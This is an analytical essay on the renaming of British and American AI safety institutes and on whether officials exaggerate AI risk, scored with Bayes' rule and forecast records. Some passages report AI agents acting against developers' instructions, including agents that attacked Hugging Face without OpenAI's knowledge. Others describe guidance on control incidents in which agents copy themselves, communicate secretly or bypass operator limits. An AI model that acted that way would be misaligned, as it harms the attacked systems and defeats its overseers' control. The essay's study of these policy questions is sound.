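Kyle gave two explanations on 24 February. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other parts of his department would deal with bias, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme and work on AI assurance (ways to check that organisations adopt AI responsibly). He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not anyone could download them. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) went further and said that the listed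 security risks had "always" been the team's priorities.

That is too strong, because *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government's founding paper of November 2023, listed biased outputs and discrimination among the effects the institute would test for. Kyle accurately described most of the institute's work, since weapons and hacking had been central from the beginning, but he also narrowed its remit and presented the narrower version as the original.

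The most alarming subject, loss of control, remained after the renaming, though many critics of Bletchley had thought it speculative. In both the letter and the statement, Kyle cited the scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He dropped the kind of harm in Kamala Harris's example of the old man and the faulty health algorithm. This strengthened the case of campaigners who had complained in 2023 that governments cared more about catastrophe than about ordinary discrimination.

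Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the social effects of AI, warned that closer ties with the defence ministry could lead to "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that cleared models for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluation kept separate from industry partnerships, but the press release that renamed the AI Safety Institute also announced a government agreement with Anthropic. She worried that "security" would make testers too easy on the companies, which is the reverse of threat inflation.

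### Washington, June 2025

Trump's government changed its policy months before it changed the institute's name. Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (White House, 2023), issued in October 2023, listed discrimination, bias, disinformation, job losses and risks to national security among the harms that irresponsible use of AI could worsen. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. His replacement order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, gave his advisers 180 days to write a new action plan and told them to review what agencies had done under Biden's order.

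The institute's remit began to change next. In March, Will Knight reported in *Wired* that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners a new agreement. The agreement dropped "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it asked of them and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". Under Trump, American officials used "bias" to mean political slant in a model's answers, whereas under Biden it had mostly meant unfair treatment of people by race, sex or income.

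On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick said it would study "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, as well as foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. That evening he told guests at an awards dinner that people would "voluntarily go" to the centre for analysis and standards. The host's account, Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), said Trump was closing the old institute. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the centre would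 continue inside NIST.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing from Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift away from reducing long-term risk and towards innovation, speed and global competition. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, by MacKenzie for the advocacy group ARI, said the centre's core mission was continuing under a new name. ARI had reason to stress continuity because it wanted Congress to fund the centre, and critics of Trump had reason to stress the change.

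The work supports MacKenzie more than the speeches do. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on biology, hacking and software development, and on how well their safeguards held. Most of those subjects reappeared on Lutnick's list of demonstrable risks. But CAISI's new remit, which included looking for foreign influence, did change some of the work. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025, its staff also counted how often they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, and found that they did so about four times as often as American models.

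### New Delhi and "Super Intelligence"

India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, called it the AI Impact Summit, and organised it around people, planet and progress. Safety was the subject of one of the seven working groups, "Safe and Trusted AI". India had its own reasons for this focus, since a country that mostly uses other countries' frontier models can gain more from cheap access to them than from talks about how American companies test them.

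On 29 September 2026, after an alarming few weeks, Trump ordered that artificial intelligence be renamed "Super Intelligence". OpenAI had just cancelled the release of its newest model over safety concerns, according to a photograph caption in Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), and there had been several reports of AI systems acting against their developers' instructions. Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House to discuss AI's risks. He signed the order hours later, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (2026).

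Trump thought AI had a branding problem, according to the headline of Morales (2026), *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico's judgement that he was trying to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Industry executives signed a separate accord to regulate themselves, which Trump praised as "morally binding". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance said on the same occasion that the administration would rather work with the companies than regulate them.

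Agencies obeyed quickly. NIST staff edited the agency's web page on artificial intelligence the day after the order. The page is now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), though it still carries its 2017 date. Within three weeks the State Department had told its diplomats to use the new term in emails, speeches, websites and job titles. Its cable exempted legal language and historical records, according to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). The headline of Dinner (2026) quotes a NASA employee describing "a lot of pressure from the administrator himself". In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office, according to *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (Sputnik, 2026). On the same day, with every flight in the country grounded, the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter for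 saying "AI" when asking whether it was to blame. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, thought he might have been joking.

The law changed much less. Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions in place for now, and Stanciuc reported that Trump had given his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one. Until then, agencies had to use the old one. *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from NIH, the government's medical research agency, copies the statute's definition of artificial intelligence but replaces "Artificial" with "[Super]", so "super intelligence" now covers even a programme that recommends films.

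CAISI became CAISSI, and the NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center, both using a label that Trump chose to make AI sound better. On 16 October both of them, with CISA, released the kind of document the old AI Safety Institute might have published. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that bypass their operator's limits. It advises developers to watch for agents that copy themselves or communicate secretly, to build ways of shutting them down fast, and to notify the government afterwards. Loss of control had thus entered official American guidance under the new label, though the guidance is voluntary.

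### What changed for each body

| Body | Name | Stated remit | Actual work | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, February 2025 | "Safety" became "Security" | Lost bias and gained crime; kept weapons, hacking and loss of control | Added a criminal misuse team; continued most earlier testing | Larger settlement four months later |
| US institute, June 2025 | AI Safety Institute became CAISI | Narrowed to "demonstrable risks"; gained foreign influence | Continued tests of weapons and hacking risks; added tests for Chinese propaganda | Same appropriation before and after |
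| US centre, autumn 2026 | CAISI became CAISSI | Much the same, with "SI" for "AI" | Continued writing guidance; evaluation reports had stopped in June | Congress had not settled 2027 by mid-November |
| NSA centre, autumn 2026 | AI Security Center became Super Intelligence Security Center | Much the same in public | Mostly classified | Classified |
| Summits, 2023 to 2026 | Safety, Seoul, Action, Impact | Moved from frontier risks towards investment and access | Bengio's scientific report continued | No common budget |

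The names changed more than the work did, at least where outsiders can see it. Even on social harms, AISI's work changed less than Kyle's statements suggested. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, published ten months after the renaming, covered political persuasion and people's use of chatbots for emotional support, topics that involve neither bias nor weapons.

NIST's work on AI incidents is an example of a name changing while the work continued. More than 400 people attended its workshop on handling AI incidents in May 2026. NIST published the findings in November as *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), although nobody in the federal government was calling the technology "SI" when the workshop took place. According to the announcement, the work stems from the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The administration had therefore asked for work on AI malfunctions within weeks of removing "safety"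 from the institute's name.

### Did officials give up something they profited from?

The retreat can be read as refuting the theory that officials shape their warnings to win money or standing. A bureau head trying to maximize a budget should keep the word "safety" as long as possible, but in 2025 it was removed from the names of two institutes within four months.

This argument holds only if officials chose the renaming and lost by it. But politicians imposed the change at both institutes: Kyle renamed the British one, and Lutnick renamed the American one under Trump's direction. There is no public sign that the head of either institute proposed it. AISI also kept warning about pathogens and rogue models, and it received more money in its £240 million settlement in June. The American institute did lose something, since its budget stayed flat and the politicians in charge of it now talked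 about innovation. But its staff had no say in the renaming, so it does not show that they were indifferent to the benefits of the word "safety".

The retreat does count against a cruder theory, that talk of danger benefits whoever is in power. An American official who kept making speeches about AI safety in the spring of 2025 would have annoyed almost everyone who could raise the institute's budget.

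### Did they take the label that paid?

The retreat can also be read as confirming the theory. Bureaus use whatever label their sponsor will fund, and by 2025 that label had changed from "safety" to "security". British ministers were about to raise defence spending, and an institute that helps the Home Office and the defence laboratory has more allies when the Treasury allocates money.

If this is right, a bureau that adopts the favoured label should do better for it, and one that gains nothing is evidence against the theory. AISI fits the theory, but nobody knows what it would have received in the same Spending Review had it still been called the AI Safety Institute, and the government gave far more to a supercomputer in Edinburgh with neither "safety" nor "security" in its name. CAISI does not fit, at least on money, because Congress gave it $10 million before it became pro-innovation and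 the same amount afterwards.

In early 2025 many people expected Trump's government to close CAISI or dismiss most of its staff, and a new name may have helped Lutnick save it. Survival is a plausible reward, and it matters a great deal to the people who work there, but counting it as one makes the theory weaker than budget maximization. If a larger budget, a flat budget and bare survival all count as rewards, only abolishing the institute would contradict the theory.

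The word "security" could also be politically risky. When Lutnick renamed the institute, he complained that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation, according to MeriTalk. He didn't object to the goal, since he promised in the same statement to keep AI systems secure. But an American official who had copied Kyle's "security" label in June 2025, expecting it to please Lutnick, might have misjudged him.

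### Did ministers lead and officials follow?

The remaining explanation is that sponsors decide how the government talks about AI, and bureaus follow their lead. If so, a bureau would not drop a word before its sponsor does or keep it for long afterwards, and two bureaus with very different sponsors would not end up with the same label.

The record fits this quite well. In Washington the president's order came in January 2025, the new research agreement in March and the new name in June. In September 2026 NIST's web staff needed one day. The American and British institutes are a rough experiment, because they did similar work, tested some of the same models together and had the same evidence about AI. Their sponsors wanted different things, and the evidence can't explain why the British one became a security institute and the American one a centre for standards and innovation.

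Giella found in December 2026 that some federal agencies were still writing "AI" more than two months after the order. Trump had by then called people who refused the new term "THE ENEMY!", according to Talking Points Memo, so the continued use of "AI" may be quiet resistance. It may also be that the agencies have too many web pages to update quickly.

A better objection is that sponsors get some of their ideas from bureaus. Kyle told the committee that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had shown "a clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months. Counting back from February 2025, that period began in August 2023, when the taskforce that became AISI was just starting work. Its testers were the obvious source for such a claim. If they were the source, AISI's staff supplied at least part of the reason for their own renaming, and the minister led the name change but relied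 on the bureau for its substance. Hogarth's remark also supports this objection, since he may have been pleased to get a name that described what his team mostly did.

The timing of Kyle's Munich speech doesn't show who influenced him. He spoke three days after Vance, and his promise to avoid "freedom of speech" answered an American complaint almost word for word. But a government can't usually agree a new team with the Home Office in three days, so he had probably decided before Vance spoke in Paris, though he could still have chosen his words with Vance in mind.

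The best explanation for the name changes is that ministers led and officials followed. We can infer little about the officials' motives from this, because selfish and dutiful officials would both change a name when a minister told them to, as they are supposed to in a democracy.

### A theory that explains both the word and its absence

A sceptic can now object that public choice theory has become unfalsifiable, because it explains officials' use of the word "safety" as a bid for a bigger budget, and explains their dropping the word as a bid for money from someone who dislikes it. Karl Popper made this kind of complaint about Alfred Adler's psychology in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. Adler could explain both acts by feelings of inferiority, which made the first man need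 to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper thought that fitting every possible act made a theory weak.

The objection is right about most after-the-fact explanations. The way to answer it is to state in advance what the sponsor wants, using evidence other than the bureau's behaviour, and then predict what the bureau will do. That evidence can be a finance ministry's guidance, an election manifesto or a president's order. A bureau whose language moved away from the sponsor's wishes would then count against the theory.

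The American case does reasonably well on this test. A reader of Trump's January 2025 order could have predicted that the institute would drop "safety" and stop talking about discrimination but keep working on national security, which the order named as a goal. All of that happened by June. The British case does worse. In January 2025 the government's main AI document was a plan for growth, and Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the most powerful models. A forecaster reading them might have guessed that Kyle would add "opportunity" or "standards" to the name, or turn the institute into a regulator. Few people could have predicted "security" at the time, although it is easy to explain now.

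Even a correct prediction may be worth little, because the rival theory often makes the same one. Let E be what the officials did. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the odds that they acted from self-interest:

new odds = old odds × P(E if self-interested) / P(E if not)

When a president orders a change of name, nearly every civil servant obeys, whether self-interested or not. The probability of the change is close to one in both cases, so their ratio is about one and seeing the change barely alters the odds that officials are self-interested. Renamings are therefore almost useless as evidence of officials' motives, although people have read a lot into them. Suppose instead that staff can choose which test results to publish, and that self-interested staff would leave out an unwelcome result 60 per cent of the time and disinterested staff 20 per cent of the time. Seeing them leave one out would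 triple the odds of self-interest. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why decisions that ministers left to officials are better evidence of motive.

AISI could provide such a test the next time its sponsor changes. Suppose a new prime minister gives a speech saying that AI policy should be about growth, while AISI keeps finding that models are improving at about the same rate. Someone who thinks officials adjust their warnings to suit their funders should predict, on the day of the speech, that AISI's reports will become noticeably calmer within a year. If independent readers who don't know the dates can't tell the earlier reports from the later ones, the prediction has failed. Burnham's arrival doesn't work as a test because the evidence got worse at about the time he took office.

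### The return of risk language in 2026

By the end of 2026 politicians were again talking about the dangers of AI, although neither institute had restored the word "safety" to its name. Trump's order of 2 June cited what the White House called "new national security considerations" and set up classified tests of frontier models. In the autumn, Burnham gave speeches on losing control of AI. Even people who liked Trump's label, "super intelligence", found they could use it to warn of danger. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, renamed its AI team after the order. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond defined super intelligence as persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts, and called preparing for it "an urgent question of national readiness". According to the summary of Terrill (2026), *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence'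 means for the Pentagon*, some experts told the military press that the term was more aspirational than accurate. That objection is fair when the term is applied to simple systems such as spam filters, but weaker for the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

In Washington, AI models changed before political incentives did. The president who signed the June 2026 order had dismissed Biden's approach in January 2025. He had the same vice-president and commerce secretary, and many of the technology executives around him still wanted light rules. But Mythos and GPT-5.5 could carry out cyberattacks far better than earlier models. The government started testing models in secret even though this was somewhat embarrassing after a year of mocking worries about safety. People who act against their earlier position are more likely to be responding to evidence than people who repeat it.

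The sequence is harder to establish in Britain, because Burnham took office in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. But his team initially showed little interest in AI, which suggests that events mattered more than the office did.

Political incentives explain the "Super Intelligence" order much better than events do. Trump signed it five weeks before the midterm elections, in a year when voters were turning against data centres and half the country was more worried than pleased about AI. He therefore had a political reason to give the technology a grander name, and nothing in the news from OpenAI that September supplied a technical one. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported the new name alongside the companies' accord, and the two make sense together as an attempt to calm the public without a law.

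In 2026 the American government's choice of label mostly followed its political interests, while what its agencies wrote under that label mostly followed events. The main exception is the halt on CAISI's evaluation reports, where the White House controlled the content as well as the label. Trump seems to have noticed that the label and the content no longer matched. On 4 December, in the week of the NSA's public warning about encryption, he told reporters that the technology was super, not artificial, and added that "sometimes it might be too super".

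## Does a gain show that the threat was exaggerated?

Many people who distrust official warnings about AI go straight from "they gain from it" to "it isn't true". Written out in full, the argument has some steps in between:

1. Officials and politicians gain from warning about AI.
2. The prospect of that gain shapes what they say.
3. What they say therefore exceeds the evidence.
4. So the public should discount it.

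This links GAIN, INFLUENCE and INFLATION in a chain and adds advice for the listener. GAIN is true of most of the people and agencies in earlier sections. AISI's budget grew, the NSA gained a task and Sunak has a legacy. CISA is an exception, because the White House proposed cutting it while fear of cyberattacks was rising.

The evidence for influence is much thinner. Ministers clearly shape the vocabulary officials use, but AISI's starkest letter came after it received its funding, and its staff have published reassuring results. Budget bids and classified briefings are secret, so outsiders could easily miss real influence.

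Even if gain does shape what officials say, that doesn't necessarily mean they exaggerate the danger. An interest can change the subject, timing or audience of a warning without changing the estimate of the danger, as when the flood agency called a press conference but kept its forecast at 80 per cent. It can also lead an official to understate the danger.

Advice to discount a warning because the speaker gains from it could be right even if no one has exaggerated. A listener who can't check the evidence has to decide how far to trust the speaker, and the speaker's interests are relevant to that decision.

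### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief by its origin when the reasons for it are available. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel discussed it in *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method* (1934). The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because experiments support it, regardless of the dream.

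Suppose a roofer says your roof leaks and offers to mend it for £4,000. If you climb into the loft and find a wet beam, the roofer's interest in the job no longer matters, and citing it as proof that the roof is sound would be the fallacy. If you can't get into the loft, the roofer's word is most of your evidence, and that evidence is weaker if the same roofer reports a leak in every house on the street.

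Most people can't check warnings about AI for themselves. They can't test a frontier model's ability to break into networks, for example, and some of the tests are secret, so it is reasonable for them to ask what the tester gains.

### How much to discount

Bayes' rule shows how much an interest should matter. It gives the probability that a threat is real after a warning:

P(real | warning) = P(real) × P(warning | real) / P(warning)

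Here P(warning) is the overall chance of a warning, whether the threat is real or not. Suppose a listener starts by giving a threat a probability of 0.3. A body that wants money warns with probability 0.9 when a threat is real and 0.6 when it isn't. The listener's probability after a warning is:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

If the body's false-alarm rate is 0.1 instead of 0.6, the same warning raises the probability to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79. The table also includes a timid body, which rarely gives false alarms but misses half the real threats.

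| Body | Warns if threat is real | Warns if it is not | Probability after a warning | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Wants money | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Timid | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.18 |

A warning from a body that wants money still raises the listener's estimate slightly. To object that "they would say that anyway" is to claim that the body warns just as often when there is no threat. If that is right, the warning is not evidence either way, and the listener should stay at 0.3. The objection gives no reason to go below 0.3, though people often do once they notice that somebody is being paid.

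A second source can make up for an unreliable first one. If a careful body independently gives the same warning as the body that wants money, the probability that the warning is correct rises from 0.39 to about 0.85. If the second source only repeats the first, the probability stays at 0.39. A warning from AISI and a minister's quotation of it should therefore count as one source.

How much a warning is discounted because its source gains from it may also make no difference to what anyone should do. If a £10 million precaution would prevent a loss of £100 million, it is worth buying whenever the probability of that loss is above 0.1, so the discount changes a government's decision only if it lowers the estimate from above 0.1 to below it. Trust in the source matters most when the precaution is expensive, as a ban on training larger models would be.

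The false-alarm rate is hard to estimate. Officials' interest in a warning suggests that the rate may be high, but doesn't show whether it is 0.15 or 0.6. A listener needs the issuing body's track record to estimate it.

### Reasons to play the danger down

Officials who talk about AI also have reasons to be timid. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) listed the dangers but said that the easy speech, and the one he really wanted to give, was about the opportunities. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, thought the nickname "Dr Doom" suited him at certain points. A politician who expects that kind of coverage will hesitate to give a warning, particularly one about extinction.

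Investment is another reason. In June, Sunak (2023) said in *PM London Tech Week speech* that he wanted Britain to be the best country in the world to start and grow a technology company. In October he argued that leading on safety would itself attract jobs and investment. That works only if investors hear that Britain has the danger under control. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which drew on secret intelligence, also concluded that "disproportionate public anxiety" might stop people adopting AI and put some of its benefits out of reach.

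Testers also depend on the companies they test. Sunak boasted that AI companies had trusted Britain with "privileged access" to their models, and gave this as a reason Britain was well placed to create the institute. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a partnership with Microsoft on safeguards and testing for dangerous capabilities. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* presents such collaboration as a strength because companies use the findings to fix their models. It probably is a strength, but it also gives AISI another reason to keep the companies' goodwill.

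Because officials have incentives both to overstate and to understate the risk, a listener can't tell from the incentives alone whether an official estimate is too high or too low. If real agencies are more like the timid body in the table, their warnings deserve a lot of trust and their silence deserves less. Silence from the careful body cuts the probability from 0.3 to 0.05, while silence from the timid one only cuts it to 0.18.

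### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American intelligence officers had to estimate from very little evidence how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had. The Soviets had shown that they could build large rockets by putting Sputnik into orbit in October 1957. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets had, or would soon have, far more missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960.

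In the national intelligence estimate of June 1961, the armed services disagreed about how many missile launchers the Soviets had ready, and each had money at stake. The Air Force was building America's land-based missiles and would get more of them if the missile gap was large. The Navy wanted missile submarines and the Army wanted troops, so both stood to lose if the Air Force took a larger share of the defence budget.

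| Estimate | Soviet launchers |
|---|---|
| Air Force, June 1961 | At least 120 |
| CIA, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Army and Navy, June 1961 | Only a few |
| National estimate after satellite photographs, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Number accepted later | About 4 |

Corona, the first successful spy satellite, returned its first film in August 1960. By September 1961 its photographs covered enough of the likely sites to establish that the missile gap was in America's favour.

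The pattern of estimates is good evidence of influence, because the three services saw much the same intelligence and their estimates lined up with their budgets. The Air Force intelligence chief's dissent from the September estimate is even better evidence. He insisted on a figure of about 50 launchers, but if he had simply lacked information in June, he should have revised his estimate further when the photographs arrived.

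But the Army and the Navy also had a budgetary interest in their estimates, and they were right. Somebody who dismissed every estimate from an agency with money at stake would have rejected the best one along with the worst, and kept the CIA's, which was also far too high. The CIA had no missile program to fund. Its analysts made an honest error, or at least one that their budget doesn't explain, when they assumed that the Soviets would build missiles about as fast as they could.

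American analysts then overcorrected. For much of the 1960s, they underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would go on to build.

Officials assessing AI risk have no evidence that could settle every argument, as satellite photographs settled the one over Soviet missile numbers in 1961. Repeatable tests come close for some abilities, such as breaking into a practice network. Rival military services at the time also had access to the secret intelligence and a reason to dispute the Air Force's missile estimate. A government loses this check if it gives secret testing of AI models to a single agency.

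### A pandemic that Britain understated

Britain's planners had an incentive to exaggerate the risk of a new infectious disease, because public health agencies get money to prepare for one. But the government's 2017 *National Risk Register* estimated that an outbreak of an emerging infectious disease might make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. Covid-19 has since appeared on the death certificates of more than 230,000 people in the United Kingdom.

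The planners treated pandemic influenza as one of the gravest risks facing the country, with up to 750,000 deaths in the worst case, but they wrongly assumed that a disease on that scale would be flu. The public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. A sceptic in 2017 who discounted official health warnings because officials benefit from them would have lowered an estimate for non-flu diseases that was already thousands of times too low.

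### The warnings to be scored

On 26 October 2023, the day of Sunak's speech, his government published its first official report on frontier AI's capabilities and risks (UK government, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, 2023). The main document, *Frontier AI*, was a discussion paper. It came with the intelligence-based annex and a paper on future scenarios by GO-Science (2023), the government's science office, which had consulted more than 50 experts. Two ministers sent the open letter on cyber threats to business leaders in April 2026.

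Anyone scoring a claim has to judge separately whether it fitted the evidence when officials made it, which is the test for INFLATION, and whether it came true. The annex is the easiest to score because its writers defined their probability terms with numbers. "Unlikely" meant a probability of 25 to 35 per cent, "highly unlikely" 10 to 20 per cent, and "almost certain" at least 95 per cent.

### Cyberattack

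In 2023 officials thought AI would make hacking faster, more effective and larger in scale, mainly by writing better scam messages and copying existing malicious software. They said current models gave attackers limited help because the models often made things up. The annex described full automation of hacking by 2025 as "unlikely".

That forecast was right, but only by a few months. In its December 2025 report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best models could do apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from less than 9 per cent in late 2023, but still struggled with long, multi-stage attacks. By the following spring, a version of Anthropic's Mythos had completed both of the institute's simulated attacks on company networks, succeeding in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability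 advancing?* (2026). The networks were small and undefended, and the testers had given the model initial access.

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, and lower is better. A forecast of 30 per cent for something that didn't happen scores 0.09, while a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25. One forecast is weak evidence about the people who made it, but officials trying to frighten the public would hardly have chosen 30 per cent. The annex also rated it "highly unlikely" that freely downloadable models would overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025, and they did not.

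Kendall and Jarvis (2026) were blunter in *AI cyber threats*, their April 2026 letter to business leaders. They wrote that AISI had found Mythos substantially better at attacking computers than any model it had assessed before. Citing AISI, they also wrote that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every eight months previously.

AISI had been more careful than the ministers. In February its staff estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 per cent reliability in one set of tests was doubling every 4.7 months. Dropping any one model from the data kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The ministers' figure of four months was just outside that range, and their sentence referred to capabilities in general, although the letter as a whole was about cyberattacks. Doubling every four months produces eightfold growth in a year,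 compared with about sixfold for doubling every 4.7 months.

This looks like a small case of INFLATION, since 4.7 rounds to five, not four. However, AISI had tested Mythos between its February estimate and the letter, and both Mythos and GPT-5.5 were well above the earlier trend. The ministers may have had a newer figure from AISI, or decided that four was closer to the truth than five. If so, they had some support, although AISI's staff thought it unclear whether the two models were the start of a faster trend. The ministers also left out AISI's caveat that its tests don't show how well these abilities work against defended systems, which is a more serious problem.

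The ministers asked businesses for little that was expensive or new. They recommended discussing cyber security at board meetings, signing up to a free alert service and getting a basic security certificate. None of this would have brought much money to the ministers' departments.

By November the ability to find software flaws had spread. Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the volunteers and companies who maintain Linux had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws. Burnham's figure for AI-assisted attacks in November suggests that this rise had begun, but it is the government's own count and depends on how officials decide whether an attacker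 used AI.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had more to gain than the two ministers. Under the October package, it is due to run the new centre for finding weaknesses and provide the platform for the Cyber Shield, and its *Cyber chief* (2026) combined a warning with a call for urgent investment in resilience. The agency's head, Richard Horne, forecast an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Yet he blamed old, neglected flaws more than AI, and the agency expected defenders to keep a structural advantage because they control their own systems. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise thought AI would make attackers faster and more efficient but was unlikely to change what they wanted. Its most specific prediction, that AI-powered malicious software is "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack on vital infrastructure by 2028, can't be checked yet.

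### Biological misuse

Sunak warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons if governments handled the technology badly. The discussion paper published that day was much milder. Officials wrote that experts disagreed about the size of the risk and that the impact of current systems was "still limited". They added that nobody knew whether AI helped more than a web search, because studies had not yet compared the two. In the annex, they judged that the need for physical supplies would "almost certainly" remain an obstacle to sophisticated attacks.

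Researchers have since made the missing comparison several times, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the results. OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4 over the internet alone, too small to be statistically significant. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with AI and without it.

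Those studies tested what people could write, while Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested what people could do in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly gave about half access to the leading models of mid-2025, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The others had only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups used harmless materials and worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

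Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3) and got further through most procedures. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

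So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It can rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one. It also did not test the models of late 2026. Because the organisers supplied the materials, it did not test the obstacle that the annex had rated "almost certain" to remain.

AI helps much more with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to Chan and colleagues. They also cite a rebuttal, which argues that laboratory trials understate the danger because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people think and current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a dangerous virus. Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which anyone had used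 AI to design a new human pathogen and shown that it worked.

This reflects very well on the discussion paper. Sunak's sentence was defensible because he said only that AI "could" make weapons easier to build, but he did not tell his listeners that the current effect was limited.

AISI's record on biology is more mixed. In December 2025 the institute reported that the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for novices with AI as for novices with only the internet, which fits the other computer-based results. It also said that in its internal studies novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. It gave no success rate for people without a model, so readers can learn very little from this about whether the model helped. The same statement would be true of Hong and colleagues' volunteers, of whom four succeeded with AI and five without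 it. AISI also found that people who used the model more were more likely to succeed, whereas Hong and colleagues found no such link in the cell-growing task. AISI's unpublished studies may contain a proper comparison, but until it publishes them, its wet lab claim is the weakest official claim about biology.

### Loss of control

In 2023 officials made their most cautious claims about loss of control. They called it "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", wrote that many experts thought it very unlikely, and noted that AI agents at the time often got stuck in loops. Sunak called it the most unlikely and extreme case. He quoted the statement on extinction that company heads had signed that May, then told people not to lose sleep over the risk "right now" and said some experts thought it would never happen.

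Some of the abilities involved have since improved quickly. In late 2023, the discussion paper reported that no AI system could copy itself and survive on the internet, although some could do parts of this. AISI later tested models on 11 such parts, including buying computing power and passing identity checks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60 per cent. As of December 2025, AISI had seen no model try to copy itself without being told to.

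In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Nobody lost control permanently, and nobody died. But the agents were acting against OpenAI's intentions and without its knowledge, which is how the discussion paper had described such a problem starting.

No one can judge how accurate the claim about extinction is. If the true risk of a catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, three years without one would still be 97 per cent likely, so we can learn almost nothing from them about whether the risk is 1 per cent or zero. The same applies to the forecast in AISI's letter of November 2026.

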